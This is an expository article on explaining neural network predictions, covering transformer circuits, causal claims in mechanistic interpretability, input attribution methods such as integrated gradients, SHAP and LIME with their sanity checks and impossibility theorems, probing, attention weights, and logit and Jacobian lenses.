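# Explaining a model's predictions from the inside: saliency, causal and mechanistic interpretability, and symbolic explanations

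## What an internal pathway is and what would count as explaining one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights and the values it computes as it runs, and they often change those values to see how the output changes. This study is needed because training produces no explanation of what the weights do. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight, can repeat every run exactly and can alter any internal value to arbitrary precision, but still typically cannot say how the network performs a given task.

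A model's prediction can be explained at different depths. An explanation can list the inputs the prediction was sensitive to, as a saliency map does for the pixels of an image. A deeper explanation names the internal parts that produced the prediction, and a still deeper one states a rule or program that those parts carry out.

### One prompt through a transformer

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 makes sense next, and the model favours those numbers.

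GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here 1732 becomes two tokens, 17 and 32. Each token then receives a vector, a list of 768 numbers in this model. From that point on, every token position carries a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, through a stack of twelve layers. Each layer adds to the sum twice, once from an attention module and once from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

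h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this recursion to show that the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything earlier layers have added, which they give as the reason transformers are suited to being analyzed in parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

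Information passes between token positions only through attention. Each attention module contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their results independently. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head performs two separable operations. The first determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The second determines what the head copies. It weights the vectors at those positions by these proportions, transforms them linearly, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the war sentence, some head has to bring the 32 forward, because the model predicts from the last position and the 32 is several tokens back.

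An MLP works on one position at a time, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Hanna and colleagues found that the last MLPs in GPT-2 small raise the probability of end years later than the start year.

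After the final layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has completed the task correctly, the tokens 33 to 99 get more probability than 00 to 32.

### Features, circuits and pathways

An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Definitions of "feature" vary. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also affect the relevant behaviour, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of a representation as a feature and use further evidence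 to determine what it means.

Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by assigning features to directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. One expected result is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, so no single label describes them accurately.

Researchers describe how features and components work together by drawing the computation as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information as the edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that someone proposes as the source of one behaviour. The pathway is the chain of parts and connections through which an input actually produces a prediction.

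In very small transformers, the circuit and the pathway can coincide exactly. Elhage and colleagues took a model with one attention layer and no MLPs and multiplied out its equations into a sum of terms, each a complete path from input tokens to logits. One path runs straight from the current token to the output and can only reflect which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other path runs through a single attention head. Larger models with nonlinear MLPs can't be broken into a sum like this, so a circuit in one of them is a hypothesis about the pathway and may leave some of it out.

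Researchers usually test such a hypothesis with an intervention, in which they set an internal value by hand and let the rest of the computation run. They may remove a component's contribution (ablation) or replace it with the value it had on a different prompt (activation patching).

### Inputs, parts and procedure

The war sentence raises three distinct questions. The first is which inputs the prediction depended on. It certainly depended on the 32, since a different start year calls for different end years. The second is which internal parts carried that dependence. Hanna and colleagues identify a circuit, a small subset of the model's computational graph. The third is what procedure those parts carry out. They might compare two numbers, or they might use a memorised table that lists the acceptable end years for each start year.

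Answering the other questions does not settle the last one, because a comparison and a table would be equally sensitive to the 32 and could occupy the same layers. Hanna and colleagues found related tasks that activate the same circuit. This counts against a table tied to this one form of sentence, but it doesn't rule out a more general table.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label correctly identifies what mattered, but it does not explain why the network went by the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who examined the network's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

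Ayonrinde and Jaburi use David Marr's three levels of analysis to locate the question of procedure. Marr's levels for an information-processing machine are the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is fully known and consists of matrix multiplications, but interpretability researchers have to discover the algorithm.

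### Pearl's three rungs

Different claims need different evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough to justify a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
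|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new attacks |
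| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have produced a refusal? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other inputs |

Suppose a team overwrites the outputs of a few attention heads, sees refusals drop across its test prompts, and reports that it has found the refusal mechanism. The experiment established only that changing these heads is enough to lower the average refusal rate. Calling them "the" mechanism also implies that refusals need these heads and that no other set of components would work as well, which the experiment did not show.

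This kind of wording is common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. The annotators assigned rungs partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguity in the field's language and is weak evidence of how many findings are wrong.

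*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proves that, for a language model, probabilities on all three rungs of the ladder take the same form as long as one conditions only on the input. They still have different meanings, since an observation concerns what happened and a counterfactual concerns what might have happened. Claims about a pathway usually involve internal values as well as the prompt, so this result does not generally justify using evidence from one rung to support a claim on the next.

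### What a symbolic explanation must supply

A symbolic explanation accounts for the network's behaviour with discrete variables and explicit rules. It can be a formula, a logical rule, an automaton or a program. The rule "GPT-2 small picks a later year" describes only the outputs, and any model that can do the task would satisfy it. To explain this network, the rule needs four things.

An explanation of a pathway needs variables and rules that connect them. For the war sentence, the variables could be S, the last two digits of the start year, and Y, a candidate for the end year. One rule could be to raise the logit of Y whenever Y is greater than S.

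Then it needs a map from activations to variables that locates S in the network, perhaps in certain directions of the residual stream at the last position after a given layer. This map makes it possible to test the rule inside the network. If those directions hold S, replacing their contents with those from a sentence about 1764 should make the model favour years above 64, even though the prompt still contains 1732. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, as an attempt to align a low-level model (the network) with a high-level one (the symbolic explanation).

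Finally, an explanation needs to state which inputs it is meant to hold for and how much error it allows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A rule that works for sentences about wars may fail for sentences about prices, but that failure refutes the explanation only if it was meant to cover prices. Error matters because a network computes with real numbers and will seldom match a crisp rule exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* objects to definitions under which an explanation either holds or does not, because explanations differ in quality and completeness, and proposes measuring distances instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi further argue that one interprets a network only at some scale of precision, and that how one measures precision already depends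 on what the explanation is for. Someone who hopes to steer a model can use a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

### Definitions, and a disputed name

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must have four properties. They are model-level, meaning they explain the network itself and not the surrounding software that samples its outputs or gives it tools. They are ontic, meaning the things they refer to really exist in the network. They are causal-mechanistic, meaning they trace a continuous chain from cause to effect. Finally, they are falsifiable. Such an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker because it requires matching only the outputs. The comparison rule and the memorised table would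 agree on every output, but at most one of them could be explanatorily faithful to GPT-2 small.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as a set of techniques for succinctly explaining a network's behaviour by reference to its internal representations and computations. They then set strict principles for what a researcher may infer. Information present in an activation may play no part in the computation. A component that matters causally may have a different role from the one its discoverer assigns. Even a correct list of roles does not establish how the components depend on one another. They illustrate the problem of roles with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain immediately disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers.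 The immediate effect came partly from the shock to other circuits, so an experimenter who saw only that effect would have misjudged what the region does.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) notes that requiring a gap-free causal chain from input to output would exclude most early work in the field, including its best-known finding, induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", for example, they find what followed the previous "A" and retrieve "B". Describing these heads does not explain how the model recognises the pattern, or how it gets from the retrieved "B" to a prediction.

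Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. Interpretability at the time mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers, and Olah has since confirmed that the term was meant to distinguish circuit analysis from them. The thread's main example was a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1, a circuit of about 50,000 parameters spread over five early layers. One of the researchers set the weights of a new detector by hand, following the algorithm the team believed it had found, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test because a wrong account would probably have failed it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to language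 models and gave the first explicit definition of the term, comparing the work to turning compiled binaries back into readable source code.

Since then, the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has broadened. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses: research that finds causal mechanisms, research that describes a model's internals in any way, research by a particular community with roots in AI safety, and all interpretability research. The dispute over the term is partly about credit, because researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models for years when the newcomers arrived, and some complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. It is also technical, since the field shares no formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) remarks. Barez and colleagues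 still require both engagement with the internals and causal claims backed by intervention. A LessWrong post, *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, reports a wider current usage that includes any technique that uses weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour. The original sense, reverse engineering, is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

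## What input attribution shows and cannot show

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. The parts are usually pixels for an image classifier and tokens for a language model. Pixel scores laid over the image make a saliency map. A good attribution would show that GPT-2 small relied on the 32 in the war sentence. Networks small enough to work out by hand make it easier to judge whether attribution could also show what the model did with the 32.

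Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose networks A and B each have two inputs, a and b, and one hidden unit. Network A computes a + ReLU(b − a), and network B computes b + ReLU(a − b), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A starts with a and adds any amount by which b exceeds it. B does the same with a and b swapped, so both networks always return the larger input. When a is 3 and b is 5, A's hidden unit outputs 2, which A adds to a to get 5. B's hidden unit outputs 0, so B returns b unchanged.

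### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes with input xᵢ when the other inputs stay fixed. For an image classifier, f is usually the logit for one class. At a = 3 and b = 5, a small change in b changes the output by the same amount and a small change in a has no effect, so the gradient is (0, 1).

Gradients go wrong where a function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

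IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the flat function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For networks A and B with baseline (0, 0), b is greater than a everywhere on the line past the baseline, so the integrated gradients are (0, 5).

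The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and credit each with the change in output it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all n! orders of the n features:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

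Here π is an order, P is the set of features that come before i in it, and v(P) is the output when only the features in P have their real values. If a goes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3 and b then adds 2. If b goes first, it raises the output to 5 and a adds nothing. The averages are 1.5 for a and 3.5 for b. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, so SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, estimates the average from samples. SHAP usually draws its baseline values from many training examples instead of using one fixed baseline.

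*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes LIME as fitting a simplified linear model around one decision. LIME makes many perturbed copies z of the input, runs the network on each, and chooses weights w that make w₀ + w·z as close as possible to f(z), usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. These weights are the attribution scores. If every copy keeps b above a, the best fit without a penalty is exactly (0, 1), the same as the gradient. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to include copies where a is larger, a also gets some weight.

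| Measurement at a = 3, b = 5 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient for (a, b) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (1.5, 3.5) | (1.5, 3.5) |
| Output with the hidden unit set to 0 | 3 | 5 |

The methods give different answers about whether a mattered, but none is wrong, because each measures something different. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the current input. Integrated gradients measure effects along one path from the baseline, where a never determines the output. The Shapley value also counts the case in which b is absent and a determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same difference for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, and called the choice between the answers "somewhat subjective".

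The scores also depend on the baseline. Moving it from (0, 0) to (4, 0) changes the integrated gradients of A and B from (0, 5) to about (−0.67, 1.67), so A now appears to have lowered the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every such method depends on choices like this, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should publish the choices with it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods built on the usual axioms tend to give similar scores, so agreement between methods is not much reassurance and may reflect shared assumptions.

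### Why the scores cannot separate A from B

Setting the hidden unit to 0 reveals a difference between networks A and B, but their attribution scores are identical. The gradient, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME all depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, which is the same for both networks, so more samples or a better baseline would not help.

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to satisfy an axiom called implementation invariance, which states that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which involves no reference to how the network is built. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to differ as a result. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations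 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), without the axiom the scores may carry information about the architecture.

Whether that is a fault depends on the question. A loan applicant who wants to know which figures on the form mattered doesn't need to know whether the bank runs network A or network B. But someone who wants to know how the network found the larger number needs the information that the axiom excludes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

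Two popular methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, break the axiom. They pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, with special rules for dividing it at each step. Gradients obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps cancel out and the result depends only on the overall function. LRP and DeepLIFT replace gradients with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule generally fails, so their results also depend on how the network computes the function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of equivalent networks whose scores differ under both methods.

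Attribution scores can differ between two networks without showing the pathway in either. One variant of LRP passes credit only to positive contributions. In network A, 3 of the output of 5 comes directly from a. The other 2 comes through the hidden unit, where b counts positively and a negatively, so b gets all of it and the scores are (3, 2). In network B the hidden unit contributes nothing and the scores are (0, 5). The method distinguishes A from B, but it still gives only one number per input. A network that computed a + 0.4b would also score (3, 2), though it has no hidden unit and does not compare a with b.

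### Randomisation tests

A saliency map can look convincing even when it depends little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that several maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data. They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in both tests cannot help anyone debug what the network learned.

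The tests used Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. Besides the gradient and integrated gradients, they covered gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value. They also covered GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at the last convolutional layer, and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the image.

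| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the object stays visible, but the signs of the scores are scrambled | Signs change, but the digit's shape is still plain |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change, however many layers are random | Some change, but the map still marks plausible parts of the digit |

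Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also stayed the same when the weights changed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both multiply the gradient by the input, so their maps still show the picture even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues also explained why edges appear so readily. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are switched on. Uniform areas switch on the same pattern of ReLUs throughout, and edges switch on a different one.

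Researchers have since challenged these verdicts. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes the random-weights test if one compares signed scores instead of absolute values. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so correct maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks, and correctly highlighted the espresso.

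Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the tests to rank methods. They blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs one by one and measured how far the network's confidence fell. By this measure Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the random-weights test. One reason is that two maps of pure noise have nothing in common, so a noisy method appears highly sensitive to the weights and does well in that test. The other is that randomising weights does not erase everything. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the originals, so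 a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test feeds the network altered pictures unlike those it was trained on, so its confidence may drop because the picture is odd. Neither set of critics disputes the narrower claim from 2018 that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, and that looking at a map is a poor way to find out whether it does. The randomisation tests do not justify ranking the methods that pass.

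Passing these randomisation tests is also no evidence that a method has found a pathway. Randomising the weights normally changes the function, so a method can pass by depending on the function alone. The plain gradient, for example, passes but cannot distinguish A from B.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Inferring from feature attributions how a model's output would respond if an input changed can be no better than guessing, even if we don't ask about the pathway between them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives the example of a clinical-trial study whose researchers read Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

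The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary in an interval around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear shape outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

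Now let the user choose between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the usual measures of such a test, here taken at their worst over all the models that fit each hypothesis. Whatever rule the user applies to the attribution scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip already achieves equality.

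An example with one feature shows why. Let x be 5 and the baseline 0. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 6 at x = 4, then falls by 1 per unit, reaching 5 at x = 5. Completeness requires x to have a score of 5 − 0 = 5 in both models, yet at x = 5 the first model is rising and the second is falling. The proof generalises this example. For any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, because one can change the function far from the input to produce the required score without altering its local behaviour. Networks A and B show a milder form of the problem, since the Shapley value of a is 1.5 but raising a from 3 to 4 leaves the output at 5.

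The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly indicates whether a feature matters for small enough changes, but it can fail for larger ones.

A worst-case theorem might have little bearing on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was near chance. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features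 were single pixels and people read heatmaps by region, but this caveat doesn't apply to the tabular results.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of features that carry nearly the same information, such as two measures of income, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer program Lean checked the proof. Of two equally good models, one can rely more on the first feature and the other more on the second, so a ranking that stays the same across models must misdescribe some of them. Sawant and Krejčí report that, in practice, classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data can yield substantially different rankings under LIME and SHAP.

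Attribution can still be useful despite these limits. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then querying the model directly. For example, to test whether ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect a diagnosis, one can vary those pixels and observe the output. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect a specified level of dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for narrow questions.

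Attribution can also reveal anomalies worth investigating. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which made no chemical sense. Explaining the anomaly required inspecting the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

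### Attribution on language models

Most of these methods predate today's language models and are hard to apply to them. A classifier gives one answer to one input, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time, adding each to the input, so each token of the answer has its own attribution. Shapley values divide a single number among the parts of the input, and free text has no obvious number to divide. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended generation.

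Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most earlier techniques suit models that read a whole text at once, and that their linear approximations miss much of what happens during generation. HETA combines the influence of one token on another across the layers, second derivatives of the output, and the information lost by masking a token. They report that it consistently beats existing methods on faithfulness and on agreement with human annotators. Agreement with annotators is a doubtful measure of quality, because people mark the words that ought to matter, and an attribution for a model that relies on the wrong words should disagree with them.

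Most measures of faithfulness for text work by deleting tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the top-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses these and two other measures to compare its own method with LIME, a gradient form of SHAP and three other methods on six language models. It tests only seven prompts, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about models with such varied uses.

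*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that attribution methods differ in the scale and density of their scores, which can affect evaluations of their faithfulness. If one method spreads its scores over forty tokens and another puts them on four, a test may compare how much of the prompt remained rather than how well each method chose tokens. A prompt with missing tokens is also unlike normal text, the same problem that blurred patches cause in photographs.

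### Whether saliency helps people

A more faithful attribution map can be less useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested attribution for image models in three practical scenarios. The maps helped people detect bias and work with images of leaves, but they did not help with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In the two scenarios where maps helped, the least useful methods were some of the best by the standard faithfulness measure, and in one of these scenarios the simplest maps helped the most. A suggested reason for the failures is that a heatmap shows where the network was responding but not what in that region drove the decision. The reader has to guess whether a highlighted patch of fur mattered for its colour, texture or outline.

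For text, attribution scores show which words mattered, but the reader has to guess why. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) notes that raw scores are of little use in practice until someone turns them into sentences, and compares those sentences with explanations that models write of their own answers. The models' own explanations are fluent and easy to get, but several studies give reason to doubt that they reflect how the model reached its decision.

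Asking people which explanation they find informative also doesn't test whether they understand the model. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool with which people group words into units before scoring them. In its user study, experts compared one attribution made by a person with two made by automatic methods, and chose the one that best informed them of the model's decision logic and correctness. Adebayo and colleagues warn that such judgments are prone to confirmation bias, since a viewer who sees the expected object outlined may take the outline as the reason for the prediction. A stronger test would have people predict the model's answers to new inputs, with and without the explanation.

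### Why "post-hoc" is the wrong dividing line

Most circuit analysis, like saliency, studies a model that has already been trained, although writers often set saliency apart from mechanistic work by calling it "post-hoc". Sawant and Krejčí use the term for techniques that researchers apply after training to explain individual decisions, and list saliency maps, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP as examples. Hanna and colleagues also studied a finished model when they traced how GPT-2 small handles the war sentence. Some mechanistic work does intervene during training. Sawant and Krejčí describe experiments that hold chosen activations fixed as a model trains, to find out how induction heads form.

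Post-hoc explanation contrasts with designing a model to be understandable from the start. Concept bottleneck models, for example, must route their computation through concepts that a person has specified. Saliency and circuit analysis are both usually post-hoc.

Input attribution can be causal, as mechanistic work is. LIME and SHAP change the input and observe what happens to the output, which is an intervention in the ordinary sense. But attribution usually measures how the output depends on the input, while mechanistic work measures what happens in between. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can also apply the same scoring techniques to internal representations, where they begin to overlap with mechanistic methods.

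Looking inside a model can still give the wrong answer. Setting the hidden unit to 0 at a = 3 and b = 5 changes A's output but not B's, which might suggest that B's hidden unit is idle. At a = 5 and b = 3, the same intervention leaves A's output at 5 but lowers B's to 3.

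## Reading internal activations without changing them

The hidden unit in network A outputs ReLU(b − a), which is positive exactly when b is larger than a, so we can tell whether b is larger by reading that unit. A language model has far more internal values, and nobody knows in advance what any of them stands for. One way to find out is to record activations on many inputs and look for patterns, without changing the computation.

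### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned, and σ turns w·h + b into a probability. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

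A probe can succeed because it learned the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. They gave every word a fixed, arbitrary label, so "dog" might always be category 17. No network learns such labels from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both scored about 97%, but the larger probe's score was much weaker evidence about the network because that probe also learned most of the arbitrary labels.

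Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe at the end of the war sentence could perhaps recover that the sentence is about a war, which is irrelevant to comparing years. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021 with amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and deleted the direction the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property, then let BERT finish its computation. Deleting part-of-speech information badly damaged BERT's predictions. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, even though probes could read it. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered to the predictions. Amnesic probing changes the activations, so it is an intervention, and it removes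 only information that a linear probe can recover.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are proportions that show how much a head draws from each position, so they can be read as an explanation of a prediction. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. In recurrent text classifiers with an attention layer, they could often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitute weights separately for each input, so there might be no trained model that would produce them. They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. A simple diagnostic model did worse with these weights than with the original ones, which suggests that the original weights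 carried information about the task.

A transformer's attention weights accurately record how heavily a head weights each position, but a position's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length of the vector being weighted. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The vector at a position also changes from layer to layer. By the middle of GPT-2, the residual stream at the token "32" can contain information from every earlier token, so a head that attends to that position may be reading something other than the number.

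### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. It rescales the residual stream after a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally converts the final stream into logits. Since the final stream is the middle one plus everything later layers add, the lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing. In GPT-2, a recognisable prediction often appears in the middle layers and gradually changes into the final one. The lens works worse in early layers and in some other models, where the stream may hold information in directions that only later layers convert into words. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, which again raises the concern that the trained part, rather than the model, produces some of the result.

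Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of 2026 allows for the later layers in a different way. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Here it records how the model's later computation would respond to a slight change in each number of an activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these matrices over a large number of token positions, all with equal weight:

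J̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ.

This gives one linear map per layer, and researchers use it to turn an activation into a list of tokens. These are roughly the words that the activation makes more likely in an average context. Averaging can hide effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score of "bank" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the two effects cancel and "bank" does not appear in the list.

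Some positions also contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens, a refinement from October 2026, therefore sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, so each layer still has one linear map. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also computes the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation, which another group had tried in its R-lens, and filters out spurious tokens at the end.

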